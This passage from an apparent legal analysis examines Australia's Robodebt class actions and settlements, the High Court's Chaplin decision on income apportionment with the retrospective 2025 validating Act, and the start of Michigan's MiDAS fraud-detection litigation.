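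Justice Murphy thought the defence had poor prospects. In his view, the Commonwealth had used the coercive powers of the state to take money it had no lawful right to, and was now asking to keep it to cover other debts it merely asserted. If it believed people owed something, it had to prove it. It had assessed the named claimants, but for the rest of the group it had filed no evidence of any debt calculated without averaging.

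He also pointed out that the Commonwealth would lose nothing if the defence failed. In the example, it could return the A$3,000, obtain the payslips, and raise a debt of A$1,000 by the procedure in the Act. The man would then have a chance to respond and a right to have the decision reviewed, neither of which he gets if the department deducts the sum from his refund without telling him.

*Kozik* partly supports this view. The council argued that its works had benefited the landowners, so it had given something in exchange for their money. The High Court of Australia's official summary, *Redland City Council v John Michael Kozik & Ors* (2024), gives three reasons why the majority rejected that argument: the council already had a statutory duty to do the work, the landowners had neither asked for it nor freely accepted it, and the defence would have undermined the Act that the council had failed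 to follow. The majority also refused to recognise a broader defence that would let a recipient keep the money if the whole history of the transaction showed that it was not unjustly enriched.

The two dissenting judges would have allowed that broader defence. They gave weight to the council's good faith, its power to levy such charges if it had followed the procedure, and its spending of the money on the works. Administrative Law Matters' *Statutory Duties, Good Consideration and Unjust Enrichment* supports the majority, arguing that the statutory scheme should prevail over good faith. On the majority's approach, a public body cannot keep money it took unlawfully because it acted honestly and put the money to good use.

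But the Commonwealth had a narrower argument that *Kozik* does not rule out. The majority quoted an English formulation that bars someone who pays by mistake from recovering money that discharged a debt they owed, but left its precise scope open. The Redland landowners owed nothing because there was no valid charge, whereas an overpaid welfare recipient may have owed a debt from the day the benefit arrived. If the Commonwealth had proved those debts at trial with payslips, its defence would have been considerably stronger than the one Justice Murphy assessed. The High Court returned in *Chaplin* (2026) to what a person still owes when the method of calculation is in doubt.

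### Who could recover

Only some class members had an averaged debt and had lost money because of it. The parties did not understand this until about June 2020, seven months into the case. The agency's records did not sort debts this way, so someone had to inspect them by hand to find out which group a person belonged to. Many people had more than one debt and belonged to more than one group.

| The person's situation | Approximate number | Restitution claim, in Justice Murphy's view | Share of the A$112 million |
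|---|---|---|---|
| Averaged debt, nothing paid | 52,000 | None | No |
| Averaged debt, some or all of it paid | 381,000 | Good prospects | Yes |
| Averaged debt later recalculated from real income records; person had paid more than the new figure | 13,000 | Good prospects | Yes |
| Recalculated debt at least as large as the amount paid, or debt calculated from the start on records the person supplied | 202,000 | Weak | No |

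The Commonwealth had demanded a total of about A$268 million from the 52,000 people who had paid nothing. They had no payments to recover, but they benefited from the declaration, which confirmed that the averaged debts were invalid.

The 202,000 people in the last row of the table had a different difficulty, because the department had calculated their final debts without averaging. Each had received an automated letter or an averaged debt and had responded by sending in payslips or bank statements, which the department used to calculate the new figure. Their lawyers argued that illegality at the start had "tainted" that figure, because the department had obtained the documents by threatening people with a debt it had no power to raise, and people would not have sent them otherwise.

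The Commonwealth called the tainting argument hopeless. If an official reviews a debt and replaces the original decision with one based on payslips, the new decision stands on that evidence, whatever was wrong with the old one. The person had owed the money since the day of the overpayment, so it was hard to see how the Commonwealth could be unjustly enriched by receiving it. Even the contradictor, whose task was to protect these people's interests, thought the argument was among the most difficult in the case.

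Justice Murphy expected it to fail. The specimen letter he saw told people "This is not a debt letter" and asked them to check the tax office's figures, and he did not find it coercive. This may be the less convincing part of his reasoning, because the same letter warned that the department might apply the tax office's figures to anyone who did not reply, the method that produced the unlawful debts. He acknowledged that the wording had changed over time and that he had not seen every version.

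His other reason, which does not depend on the wording, was that the department had a statutory power to require people to hand over payslips and bank statements. If a court had set aside a "tainted" debt, the department could have used that power to obtain the same records and raise the debt again. At best, the claimants would have recovered interest for the period when the Commonwealth held the money too early. By the same logic, a person whom an opaque model wrongly singles out for investigation has little prospect of recovering money that the investigation proves they owed.

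### Why negligence looked weak

The claimants also said that the Commonwealth should have taken reasonable care when it assessed their entitlements, gathered evidence of their income and raised debts. Both sides accepted that no established duty of care covered this. The court would have had to create one despite twenty years of decisions against doing so.

This line of cases began with two brought by people named Scott. In the first, a two-to-one majority of the Federal Court held on appeal that the social security department had no common law duty to tell people about benefits they might be able to claim. In the second, *Scott v Pedler*, the trial judge described the extensive system for reviewing welfare decisions as "a powerful indication" that Parliament did not want people to challenge those decisions indirectly by suing for damages. An appeal court agreed that officials owed no duty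 to decide claims carefully and promptly. Later judges applied the same reasoning to claims by a man who said Centrelink had contributed to his mental illness and by a person whose disability pension it had refused.

Justice Murphy accepted that the duty alleged in *Prygodicz* was different, but still thought the claimants unlikely to establish it.

The reasoning in the *Scott* cases depends on review being an adequate substitute for damages, and Robodebt is evidence against that. The Administrative Appeals Tribunal decided against averaging about 29 times, the last in or before May 2017, but the department kept applying the method to other people for more than two years afterwards. Justice Murphy wrote that the Commonwealth could have avoided the hardship and distress if it had heeded the tribunal, or had appealed so that a court could settle the question.

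He did not use this to distinguish the *Scott* cases. A future claimant might argue that review cannot replace a duty of care where an agency keeps losing and continues anyway. The argument has some force for any automated system that applies one rule to thousands of people, most of whom will never ask for a review. But it would have to overcome several appeal decisions, and the same system of review will exist in most areas of welfare law.

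Justice Murphy was more receptive to the claimants on the risk of unlimited liability. Courts hesitate to award damages for purely financial loss because a defendant might become liable for an unlimited amount to an unlimited number of people. He was not persuaded that this concern applied to the Commonwealth, which knew, or could find out, whom it had sent demands to and what they were likely to lose. The same will often be true of a deployer whose system records every decision.

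Winning in negligence would not have added much in any case. Most of the financial loss was money the claimants were already seeking in restitution. They also sought damages for stress, anxiety and stigma, but they did not allege a recognised psychiatric injury, and none of the six had filed medical evidence of one. Australian courts do not generally compensate ordinary distress in a negligence claim. The claimants relied on a High Court decision that had awarded damages for disappointment, but that case concerned a breach of contract. They could find no Australian case that had awarded such damages where negligence caused financial loss.

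### What the A$112 million paid for

Justice Murphy regarded the A$112 million settlement as mainly a compromise over interest. The contradictor estimated that the interest claims were worth between A$39 million and A$194 million, assuming three years' simple interest on A$721 million. The lower figure used a rate of 1.8 per cent, based on five-year bonds. The higher used 9 per cent, which the Commonwealth might have earned by putting the money in its investment fund. Justice Murphy thought 9 per cent unrealistic because nobody had shown what the Commonwealth did with the money. He expected a court to use its own standard rate, which averaged about 5.5 per cent. At that rate, interest would be about A$40 million for one year and A$119 million for three, so the settlement was near the top of the likely range.

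The claimants might also have received much less. The Commonwealth relied on a 1998 High Court case in which two judges doubted that any free-standing right existed to interest on money that a defendant had unjustly held and then repaid. A statute allows the Federal Court to award interest, but the Commonwealth argued that the statute does not cover money refunded before a lawsuit begins. On that view, the filing date mattered a great deal, because the claimants sued in November 2019, before the main refunds began in July 2020. A deployer that discovers its mistake and repays everyone before anybody sues could have a good chance of avoiding interest.

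After A$8.4 million in costs approved at that stage, the settlement left an average of about A$260 for each of the roughly 394,000 people entitled to a share. The payments varied with how much money the Commonwealth had taken and how long it had kept it. Gordon Legal put the financial benefit since the case began at more than A$1.2 billion, including refunds and cancelled debts. The contradictor objected that the Commonwealth had announced the refunds and cancellations months before the settlement. Justice Murphy agreed that the settlement itself was not worth A$1.2 billion, but he did not think the refunds were unrelated to the lawsuit.

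Williams, McEwan and Carter (2021), in *Robodebt class action settlement proves monetary compensation not an essential ingredient of a settlement*, criticise the settlement for leaving almost a third of the group without payment, and ask why the class included people with such weak claims. Their count of 202,000 leaves out people who had paid nothing towards an averaged debt. Including them brings the total to about 254,000, or nearly two in five, according to the Federal Court of Australia's summary of the judgment. Everyone left without payment gave up the right to bring the same claims again, except any who were among the 680 objectors whom Justice Murphy allowed to leave the class. The claimants' lawyers had tried to get something for the 202,000, but the Commonwealth refused, and Justice Murphy thought their claims would probably have failed at trial.

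Even people with good claims received nothing for harm that had not enriched the Commonwealth. Harold Baeck, a welder, told the court that he had cut a debt of about A$3,000 to A$400 by spending about six months collecting paperwork from former employers and job agencies, work that restitution does not cover. Jennifer Miller, whose son died by suicide after receiving debt collectors' letters, objected that the settlement did too little for people who had suffered psychologically, and that those responsible would escape accountability. The class action had not sought damages for psychiatric injury, but Justice Murphy proceeded on the assumption that group members would lose the right to sue for it. A much larger payment, the A$548.5 million in the Federal Court of Australia's *Notice of Proposed Settlement* (2025), was proposed only after the case had turned to misfeasance in public office.

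## The 2026 settlement: what officials knew

The 2021 settlement mainly paid interest on money that the Commonwealth had taken and was refunding separately. It paid nothing for illness, or for the deaths that families linked to the debts. The legal grounds of the claim largely explain this. Unjust enrichment covers only what the Commonwealth received, and Justice Murphy doubted that the Commonwealth owed anyone a duty of care. Misfeasance in public office covers harm as well as lost money and does not depend on a duty of care, but the claimant has to prove what an official knew, or what risk the official chose to ignore.

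In 2021 the claimants had little evidence that ministers and senior officials knew the scheme was unlawful. Justice Murphy wrote in the Federal Court of Australia's judgment that the claimants could show these people should have known averaging was unreliable, but that proving they actually knew the scheme was unlawful was "quite another thing". He said one should usually choose a "stuff-up" over a conspiracy as the explanation. Neither side planned to call any of the ministers or officials as witnesses, so the evidence was all in documents. A trial judge would also have had to weigh how serious and how unlikely the accusation was before accepting it.

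### The 2014 advice and the 2015 Cabinet proposal

In August 2022 a new government set up the royal commission, which reported in July 2023 and published much evidence that the claimants had lacked. A notice that the Federal Court of Australia ordered for group members says the claimants did not have it because it was not relevant to their claims at the time. This explanation is only partly convincing, because from September 2020 the claimants did make allegations about what officials knew, though the trial was then two months away.

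In discovery, a party has to hand over documents that bear on the issues in dispute, so a claimant who knows too little to accuse officials of acting unlawfully may never receive the documents that would support the accusation. The royal commission could ask for such documents without first accusing anyone.

The commission's account, which Justice Beach quoted at length in the Federal Court of Australia's 2026 judgment, begins in late 2014, when Human Services, the department that paid benefits, wanted to use averaging. Lawyers at Social Services, the department responsible for welfare policy, pointed out that the legislation required officials to consider what a person actually earned or received each fortnight, and worried that averaging might not comply. Policy staff added that a debt calculated this way might be wrong. Amato's barristers made both objections five years later.

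In February 2015 Human Services put the idea to the two responsible ministers in a document called an Executive Minute, and told them that, according to Social Services, the scheme would need new legislation. Scott Morrison, then Minister for Social Services and later prime minister, signed the minute on 20 February, agreeing that officials should develop the proposal and work on the necessary legal changes.

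By 3 March officials had drafted a Cabinet proposal that said no legislation was required. It did not mention averaging or any legal risk. It also said the new approach would not change how income was assessed, a claim the commission called false. Cabinet approved the scheme as part of a package the government expected to save A$1.7 billion over five years. The commission found that Morrison knew the proposal still involved averaging, did not ask why the legal position had reversed, and so "allowed Cabinet to be misled".

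The evidence of what officials knew was a legal opinion, a signed minute and a Cabinet proposal that contradicted both, so nobody needed to inspect the software to establish it. The evidence became public because a government chose to hold an inquiry into a scheme its political opponents had introduced, and claimants cannot count on that happening.

The commission thought the scheme's unfairness, "probable illegality" and cruelty had become apparent by the beginning of 2017, almost three years before it ended, and that the government should have abandoned or drastically revised it then.

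### Reopening a finished case

On 23 September 2024, more than three years after Justice Murphy approved the settlement, two group members, Nathan Knox and David Mandell, asked for extra time to appeal against his decision. They argued that a judge who had seen the new evidence could not have found A$112 million within the range of reasonable outcomes. If they won, the claimants could return to the class action and allege misfeasance.

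The claimants first had to persuade an appeal court to hear a very late appeal and admit new evidence. Winning that appeal would only have given them the chance to run a trial. Omni Bridgeway, a company that finances lawsuits for a share of the proceeds, paid part of the cost. Justice Beach accepted that no other funder was likely to have taken the case, and that the claimants might not have pursued it without funding. The company asked for A$71.25 million of the compensation, and he allowed it A$35 million.

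No appeal court heard the challenge to the 2021 settlement, although The New Daily's *Australia's biggest class action settlement approved* reported that lawyers had "successfully appealed" it. The hearing was due in August 2025, but the parties went to mediation on 2 July and reached an agreement the next day. Because the Commonwealth consented, Justice Beach could set the 2021 approval aside under a procedural rule on 23 June 2026 without deciding whether the new evidence justified it. It is therefore still uncertain whether later evidence of what officials knew is enough to undo an approved settlement. On the same day, he allowed the claimants to add misfeasance to their case and approved a settlement of that claim.

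The Commonwealth agreed to pay up to A$548.5 million on top of the earlier A$112 million. The new amount consists of A$475 million for compensation, up to A$13.5 million for legal costs, and up to A$60 million for running the payment scheme. The Commonwealth again admitted no liability, although Attorney-General Michelle Rowland called Robodebt "illegal and immoral" when announcing the deal in *Robodebt Class Action Appeal Settlement*.

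### Applying misfeasance to an automated scheme

Justice Beach set out four elements of misfeasance. He did not go through the evidence under each one, but the material he described fits them as follows.

| What a claimant must prove | Evidence about Robodebt |
|---|---|
| An act was beyond power, and so invalid | The Commonwealth's concession that it had no proper legal basis for debts based only on averaging |
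| A public officer did it while purporting to carry out public duties | The official work of the five people accused: the secretary, a deputy secretary, the general manager for business integrity and the chief counsel at Human Services, and a deputy secretary at Social Services |
| The officer knew the act was unlawful or was recklessly indifferent to that, and also intended harm, knew it was likely, or was recklessly indifferent to the risk | The 2014 advice, the February 2015 minute, the tribunal decisions against averaging, and the problems that were well known by early 2017 |
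| The act caused the claimant damage | The money collected, and evidence of psychiatric illness and of deaths connected to the debts |

The third element would have been the hardest to prove. The lawyers in 2014 said that averaging might be inconsistent with the legislation, and an official could have read that and honestly disagreed. The claimants had alleged actual knowledge in 2020, but it helped them that misfeasance does not require it. An official need only have seen a real risk that the scheme was unlawful and gone ahead without caring. That is still more than carelessness, and a court will not assume it. Holding Redlich's *Federal Court confirms high bar for misfeasance in public office* (2020) describes another class action, which the court dismissed. The court held that claimants need probative evidence of an official's bad faith and cannot rely on speculation about the official's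 state of mind.

The claimants also had to show that the same official knew people were likely to be harmed, or disregarded the risk. In 2015 the main evidence was the policy advice that debts might be wrong. By 2017 the tribunal had rejected averaging many times and the minister was facing reports of suicides, so it was much harder for anyone running the scheme to deny knowing of the danger. Justice Beach thought the case was stronger from 2017 onwards.

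To assess the settlement, the judge relied on the royal commission's report. He noted that the report was hearsay and opinion, which he could use for that purpose but which a trial judge would not ordinarily accept as proof. Both sides wanted him to approve the deal, and none of the barristers appeared for the five officials. He expected much of the argument at a trial to be about what each official had been thinking. The settlement ended the claim before any court found an official liable.

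### Making the Commonwealth pay

Five public servants could not have compensated several hundred thousand people, so the claimants also had to make the Commonwealth liable for what the officials did, which they could do in two ways.

Under vicarious liability, an employer has to pay for wrongs its employees commit in the course of their work, even if the employer is not at fault. Justice Beach saw no basis here for the Commonwealth to argue that an official who knowingly breaks the law is no longer doing the job. The officials were operating a government debt collection programme that ministers and Cabinet had approved, and all the proceeds went to the Commonwealth.

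Direct attribution treats the officials' acts as the Commonwealth's own because the Commonwealth authorised them or later adopted them. Justice Beach thought the minister's direct involvement from 2017 put the Commonwealth's responsibility "beyond doubt". However hard it might be to prove misfeasance against the officials, he expected "smooth sailing" from that finding to the Commonwealth's liability.

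Vicarious liability still requires at least one employee who committed the whole wrong. Robodebt's rule was simple enough for one official to understand both the rule and the legal objection to it. In an agency that uses a trained model, the data scientists may know how often the model is wrong and the lawyers may know what the statute requires, while the executive who approves its use knows neither. A misfeasance claim seems unlikely to succeed unless somebody has warned that executive, preferably in writing. An opaque system can therefore protect the people in charge of it, because they can honestly say they did not understand what it was doing.

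Justice Beach said in closing remarks, which he described as personal, that ministers must inform themselves of the technical and legal complexities of automated systems, and that generative AI would increase the risks at least as much as the benefits. But a minister who never asks how a system works may only have been careless, which is not enough for misfeasance.

### What the anti-corruption commission concluded

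In a sealed chapter of its report, the royal commission referred six people to the National Anti-Corruption Commission (NACC), which investigates corruption in the federal government. Robertson's *Report to the Inspector of National Anti-Corruption Commission* (2025) records that the NACC received the referrals in July 2023 and announced in June 2024 that it would not investigate, essentially because an investigation would add nothing of value in the public interest. But according to its *Operation Myrtleford executive summary*, the NACC opened an investigation in April 2025, examined all six people and gathered evidence from more than 40 witnesses.

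The National Anti-Corruption Commission's *Operation Myrtleford Investigation Report*, published in March 2026, found that two of the six had engaged in serious corrupt conduct. One was Mark Withnell, general manager for business integrity at Human Services, a post listed in the misfeasance claim. In 2015 he told two Social Services officials that the scheme would not involve averaging, although he knew and intended that averaging would be central to it. Social Services had objected to averaging, so his assurance helps to explain how the demand for legislation disappeared between the February minute and the March proposal.

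Serena Wilson, a deputy secretary at Social Services, misled the Commonwealth Ombudsman, who investigated the scheme in 2017. The commission found that she left the 2014 legal advice out of one response. In another, she claimed that the advice concerned a different proposal and that Social Services had dropped its objection after Human Services changed its plans for averaging.

These findings do not amount to misfeasance, because an official can deceive others about what a system does while believing that it is lawful. The commission thought it possible that by late February 2015 two colleagues had persuaded Withnell that the scheme did not need legislation. A civil court might still treat the deception as evidence of indifference to the law, particularly when the people deceived had raised the legal objection.

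The commission found no corrupt conduct by the other four, whom Information Age's *Commission finds serious corrupt conduct in Robodebt rollout* identifies as Morrison and the officials Kathryn Campbell, Catherine Halbert and Annette Musolino. According to SBS News' *Robodebt inquiry clears Scott Morrison but finds two others corrupt*, the commission blamed shortcomings in the departments for Morrison's failure to realise that the advice was misleading. Morrison (2026), in *Statement regarding NACC rejection of Robodebt Royal Commission findings regarding Morrison conduct*, said this cleared him of the royal commission's allegation that he had misled Cabinet. The royal commission had applied a different test, considering whether Morrison had met a minister's responsibility to make inquiries, whereas a finding of corruption requires something like dishonesty or an improper purpose.

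The commission did not refer Withnell or Wilson to prosecutors. It said referral would have been appropriate if there had been enough admissible evidence, but what they told its investigators cannot be used as evidence against them in a criminal case. Withnell told the investigators that he had written the changes that made it appear there would be no averaging. The commission thought that without that statement there would be reasonable doubt about how far he was involved and what he intended.

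### Who receives what

The new settlement pays some people whom the 2021 settlement left out. People who paid nothing towards an averaged debt, or who paid no more than their recalculated debt, may still have become ill or lost income because of the original demand.

| The person's situation | Fixed payment | Individual assessment instead? |
|---|---|---|
| Averaged debt, some or all of it paid | A$1,750, no proof of loss needed | Yes |
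| Averaged debt later recalculated from other information; person had paid more than the new figure | A$1,750, no proof of loss needed | Yes |
| Averaged debt, nothing paid | A$1,000, with proof of loss | Yes |
| Averaged debt later recalculated; new figure at least as large as the amount paid | A$1,000, with proof of loss | Yes |
| Close to someone whose death an averaged debt contributed to, and psychiatrically ill as a result | None | Yes, the only option |
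| Debt calculated from the start on information the person supplied | None | No |

In an individual assessment, a person can claim up to A$20,000 for distress and inconvenience that followed from a financial loss, and up to A$50,000 for physical injury or a recognised psychiatric illness, with medical evidence. Claims for financial loss (excluding the debt itself) and for aggravated damages, which compensate for conduct that made the harm worse, are uncapped. Claimants must show that the debt materially contributed to their loss or injury, but they do not have to connect it to anything inside the computer system. If claims exceed the fund, the administrator will reduce these assessed payments proportionately, but the evidence before Justice Beach suggested that people would receive close to the full amount.

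Bereaved relatives were not part of the original class action. At the 2026 hearing, Justice Beach acknowledged the courage of two mothers, including Jennifer Miller, who had objected to the 2021 settlement after losing her son.

Unlike in 2021, people had to register to be paid, and only about a third did. Justice Beach did not treat this as a sign of either support or discontent. He reasoned that publicity should have encouraged people to register, but that many group members probably struggle with any official process. Those who did not register receive nothing but are still bound by the settlement unless they opted out, and any leftover compensation returns to the Commonwealth. Services Australia's *New robodebt class action settlement*, last updated in October 2026, says the administrator expects to make the fixed payments by March 2027 and to begin paying individual assessments in mid-2028.

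The settlement binds the people in the table's last row but pays them nothing, as in 2021. Five objections concerned their exclusion, and one objector protested that they had "done nothing wrong". Justice Beach considered the exclusion fair because these people had received letters from the scheme but never an unlawful debt. A misfeasance claim requires an invalid act, which would be hard to show where the department had calculated a debt from the person's own records.

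## Chaplin: an unlawful method and a debt that survived

The 2026 settlement paid nothing to people whose debts Centrelink had calculated from their payslips. Payslips are much better evidence than a yearly tax total, but for years Centrelink had also been using them unlawfully. Matthew Chaplin challenged a debt calculated this way. He lost in court, even though the government had already conceded that the method was unlawful.

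### Splitting a week's pay

Chaplin was a student who worked casual shifts at a grocery store. From July 2014 to June 2015 he also received Youth Allowance, a benefit that fell as his income rose. The store paid him each Thursday for the previous Monday to Sunday, but his benefit fortnights ran from a Thursday to a Wednesday. Every second working week was therefore split between two benefit fortnights.

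In the week of 4 to 10 August 2014 he earned A$473.55. His payslip gave the hours but not the days, and one fortnight ended on Wednesday 6 August. Under income apportionment, Centrelink divided the pay by seven, which gave A$67.65 a day. It counted three days' pay (A$202.95) in the earlier fortnight and four days' pay (A$270.60) in the later one.

Unlike income averaging, apportionment used Chaplin's actual pay for a known week, so any money it put in the wrong fortnight was misplaced by only a few days. If he had worked only on the Monday and the Wednesday that week, he would have earned the whole A$473.55 in the earlier fortnight. Such an error could change what he owed, because students could build up credit in low-earning fortnights and use it to protect their benefit in later ones.

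The law required Centrelink to count income in the fortnight in which a person "first earned, derived or received" it. Another provision let officials spread employment income over the days of one fortnight, but not across two. According to the Senate Community Affairs Legislation Committee (2025), staff generally misread that provision as permitting apportionment across fortnights. The practice dated from at least the early 1990s. *Evidentiary Burdens and the Recovery of Social Security Debts* (Rudge and O'Donovan, 2026) traces its use in the department's software to 2003 and cites a sample in which it appeared in 399 of 420 recalculations.

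### From A$911.98 to A$806.16

Chaplin had himself made a mistake by reporting his pay after tax, when Centrelink had asked for the amount before tax. Nobody suggested that he meant to deceive. In April 2019 the tax office's figures revealed that he had reported A$29,984 when he should have reported A$36,932. He sent in his payroll records, but the store had no record of the days he had worked. That October the department demanded back A$911.98 of the A$2,804.02 it had paid him.

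While Chaplin was seeking reviews of that decision, the department abandoned apportionment. In mid-2021 it stopped raising debts for the affected years, and in 2023 the Commonwealth Ombudsman found the method unlawful and the government conceded the point. If nobody could tell when a person had earned their pay, the department instead counted it in the fortnight they received it. Under this method Chaplin owed A$806.16, A$105.82 less than before.

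In January 2024 a tribunal member ruled that apportionment had been lawful and that the replacement was not. The department then had to appeal against a decision that supported its old method. A second tribunal panel rejected both sides' arguments and held that Chaplin earned each week's pay on the Sunday, which also produced a debt of A$806.16. In July 2025 three judges of the Full Federal Court agreed that the second panel was wrong, because a casual employee earns pay by working. But two of them dismissed Chaplin's appeal because they thought the department's replacement method was right and led to the same debt.

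Neither side defended apportionment in court, and the High Court did not rule on it. The Full Federal Court majority remarked only that the Act at that time "did not provide for apportioning income". As with averaging in *Amato*, the claim that apportionment was unlawful rests mostly on the government's concession.

### Income with no known date of earning

Both sides accepted that Chaplin had earned the A$473.55 before he received it on 14 August. They disagreed about what officials should do if they did not know which fortnight he had earned it in.

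| Approach | Counted in the fortnight ending 6 August | Counted in the fortnight beginning 7 August |
|---|---|---|
| Income apportionment | A$202.95 | A$270.60 |
| The department's replacement method | Nothing | A$473.55 |
| Chaplin's argument | Nothing | Nothing |

Chaplin argued that income could be counted only in the fortnight in which he first earned it. If the department could not identify that fortnight, it could not count the income. Justice Kennett, who dissented in the Full Federal Court, agreed. He reasoned that the Act gives a "single correct answer" to what a person was entitled to, and that missing timesheets cannot change that answer.

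The High Court unanimously preferred the department's reading. An official must count income in the earliest fortnight in which the official can be satisfied, on the available material, that the person had earned, derived or received it. For the A$473.55, that was the fortnight of payment.

The judges relied first on the Act's wording. It said that income "is to be taken into account", which they thought was incompatible with leaving it out. They also pointed out that the formula is a set of instructions for officials, who use it to set current payments as well as to calculate old debts. They reasoned that Parliament was unlikely to have wanted extensive inquiries into every payslip, because it had told the department to deliver benefits promptly and cheaply. They also thought that a recipient who had given incorrect information should not profit from the resulting gap.

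Justice Kennett had objected that on this reading the legal test depends on which evidence survives. The High Court was less troubled by that, saying that the rate did not have to be wholly independent of what officials think or do, and that only a court could determine it conclusively.

### Who had to prove the debt

Chaplin also argued that before demanding money, the department had to be satisfied that he was not entitled to a particular payment. The Full Federal Court majority reasoned instead that no reasonable official could be satisfied that he was entitled to everything he had received, because he had under-reported his income throughout. They accepted that the department would have to prove the debt if it sued him, but said that the task of producing evidence can shift to a person whose wrongdoing has made proof difficult, or who alone has the evidence.

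Rudge and O'Donovan criticise this reasoning. The principle goes back to a 1722 case in which a goldsmith refused to return a jewel to a chimney sweep's boy, leaving him unable to prove its value. Chaplin had not caused the gap in the evidence. No law required him to write down which days he worked, and employers have to keep such records for seven years at most. The department had the power to demand information at the time but did not use it. On these facts their criticism seems right, because Chaplin's reporting mistake had nothing to do with the missing dates.

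The High Court did not adopt the majority's reasoning about shifting the burden. It said that an official who issues a debt notice must reasonably form the opinion that a debt of a particular amount exists, based on the available information and a correct understanding of the law. The Court's reading of "first" made the department's task much easier, because a payslip can show when an employer paid someone even if it cannot show when they worked.

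This does not justify income averaging, because a yearly total shows neither the fortnight in which a person earned the money nor the one in which they received it.

### Why Chaplin still owed the money

Under the Social Security Act, a debt arises when a person receives a payment they are not entitled to. An error in later calculating the amount does not cancel the debt, because the calculation did not create it. A tribunal conducting merits review can also replace an incorrect calculation with a correct one. The High Court held that the tribunal's mistake about Sundays was immaterial because the correct method gave the same figure.

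Abandoning apportionment therefore reduced Chaplin's debt by about 12 per cent. In *Amato*, the department recalculated the debt from real pay records and found that only A$1.48 was owed. Both claimants had a good objection to the department's method, but Chaplin had still been overpaid by hundreds of dollars.

A deployer that used an unlawful method can therefore recalculate lawfully and keep whatever the new calculation supports. This means a claimant who knows the method was wrong still has to work out what a lawful one would have produced. The Commonwealth's "juristic reason" defence in *Prygodicz* rested on a similar idea, but the Commonwealth had no proper calculation for most of the group.

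### Changing the law afterwards

The Office of Impact Analysis' *Resolution Approach for Income Apportionment* (2025) estimates that apportionment may have affected 5.5 million debts, worth A$4.4 billion and held by around three million people. These figures are upper limits because officials would have to read each file to know which method Centrelink had used. Rudge and O'Donovan cite a narrower departmental estimate of 1.7 million people and A$2.9 billion for the years from 2003.

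The totals are also the full value of the debts, and apportionment inflated them by a much smaller amount. When officials recalculated a sample by the replacement method, the total fell by about 7 per cent. Roughly 35 to 40 per cent of the people in the government's sampling would have owed slightly more without apportionment.

The government considered waiving all the debts or recalculating the affected ones. It rejected both options, arguing that reopening such old debts would distress people and occupy thousands of officials for years. Instead, it changed the law retrospectively through a bill that passed on 26 November 2025, less than three weeks after the High Court agreed to hear Chaplin's appeal.

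The Parliament of Australia's *Social Security and Other Legislation Amendment (Technical Changes No. 2) Act 2025* covers pay from employment between July 1991 and 6 December 2020. A 2020 reform had solved the problem for later periods by making Centrelink count income when the employer pays it. The Act provides that a past decision "is taken never to have been" invalid merely because an official apportioned income. For new decisions about the old period, officials must follow this order.

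1. Count the pay in the fortnight in which the person earned it, if the information they hold identifies that fortnight.
2. Otherwise, apportion it, if they know which payroll period it relates to.
3. Otherwise, count it in the fortnight in which the person received it.

An official assessing payslips like Chaplin's today would therefore usually have to apportion the income on them. The High Court was interpreting the earlier law, and the method it approved in June 2026 had already become a last resort.

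The Act does not extinguish a cause of action based on an "accrued general law right", meaning a right from judge-made law rather than statute. Such causes of action probably include claims in unjust enrichment. But after *Chaplin*, a claim of this kind might be worth only the difference between the apportioned debt and the recalculated one, which for Chaplin was A$105.82.

### The payments, and the arguments about them

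The Act also set up the Income Apportionment Resolution Scheme. The government proposed payments of A$200 to A$600, depending on the original size of the debt, and Lye (2026), the secretary of the Department of Social Services, confirms the maximum of A$600 for each eligible debt. Centrelink must have raised the debt before 5 December 2025, and the debt must relate at least partly to the period from 20 September 2003 to 6 December 2020. People must apply for a payment, and those who accept one release the Commonwealth from all claims over apportionment. Those who refuse the offer keep the right to sue.

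The government's response to the Full Federal Court's ruling, the Department of Social Services' *Income apportionment Full Court of the Federal Court decision*, called apportionment "a genuine misinterpretation of the law". It said the median affected debt was A$330, the average debt was 19 years old, and the method had spared recipients paperwork. The Ombudsman had accepted that the agencies genuinely misunderstood the law, though a second investigation found they had not done enough to fix the problem.

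Victoria Legal Aid, which represented Chaplin in the High Court, emphasised that the government was keeping money it had collected unlawfully. In *High Court decision provides important clarity for up to three million people* (2026), it called on the government to contact the people affected, since many will not know that they can apply. It also called for a six-year limit on pursuing welfare debts, as the royal commission had recommended. A time limit would address the delay that caused Chaplin's difficulty. The department questioned his income nearly five years after he began receiving the benefit, when nobody could say which days he had worked.

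Rudge and O'Donovan consider the payments inadequate for most debts, because they reflect average differences and are capped at A$600 regardless of the debt's size. The sample figures make this doubtful for a typical debt, since 7 per cent of A$330 is about A$23. The criticism is stronger for debts of many thousands of dollars, and stronger still for people with criminal convictions, because a lower debt might have meant a lighter sentence or no charge. Prosecutors have identified 159 people prosecuted between 2018 and 2023 whose debts involved apportionment, and the Act provides no way to revisit their cases.

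According to the Senate Community Affairs Legislation Committee, Parliament's human rights committee asked the minister whether validation was consistent with the right to an effective remedy. The payments only partly address that concern, because people must give up their remaining claims to get them.

### Why Robodebt ended differently

The Commonwealth recalculated some Robodebt debts from real income records, but it refunded or cancelled most of those based on averaging. Apportionment started from payslips, so officials could recalculate the debts using the information on file, and the sample suggests that most of the money would still have been owed. To recalculate the averaged debts, the department would have needed pay records for several hundred thousand people, and it could not assume that those records would show any debt.

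Parliament did not validate Robodebt's averaging in the 2025 Act, which expressly excludes each version of the programme from April 2015 onwards. The official explanation was that averaging and apportionment are distinct methods, but the timing probably mattered as well. When the minister introduced the bill in September 2025, the Commonwealth had already consented to a declaration that averaged debts were invalid, refunded most of the money and agreed to the second settlement. Validating averaging would have meant reversing all of that. It would also have made people like Amato liable for thousands of dollars they had never been overpaid, whereas validating apportionment mostly confirmed debts that were roughly the right size.

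## Michigan's automated fraud findings: claims against the state and its contractors

Unemployed people in Michigan sued the state, its officials and the companies that helped to build its automated fraud system. Their main complaint was that the state had accused them of fraud without telling them why or giving them a fair chance to answer. Lawyers challenging Robodebt focused instead on the department's evidence that people owed money, although the two systems used similar arithmetic.

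### How MiDAS found fraud

Michigan's Unemployment Insurance Agency began using the Michigan Integrated Data Automated System, or MiDAS, in October 2013. Until August 2015, the system could issue a fraud finding without any employee deciding the case. According to the dissenting judge in the federal appeal *Cahoo v. SAS Institute, Inc.* (Sixth Circuit, 2023), an investigation usually began either when a former employer objected to a person's claim or when the system compared the person's benefits with their taxable pay for the quarter.

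For that comparison, MiDAS divided the quarter's pay by 13 weeks. A woman who received benefits in January and earned US$1,300 from a new job in March would appear to have earned US$100 a week even while she was out of work. The courts call this income spreading. Robodebt averaged income in the same way, but over longer periods. The method works badly for unemployment benefits because people claim them between jobs, so their earnings tend to be uneven.

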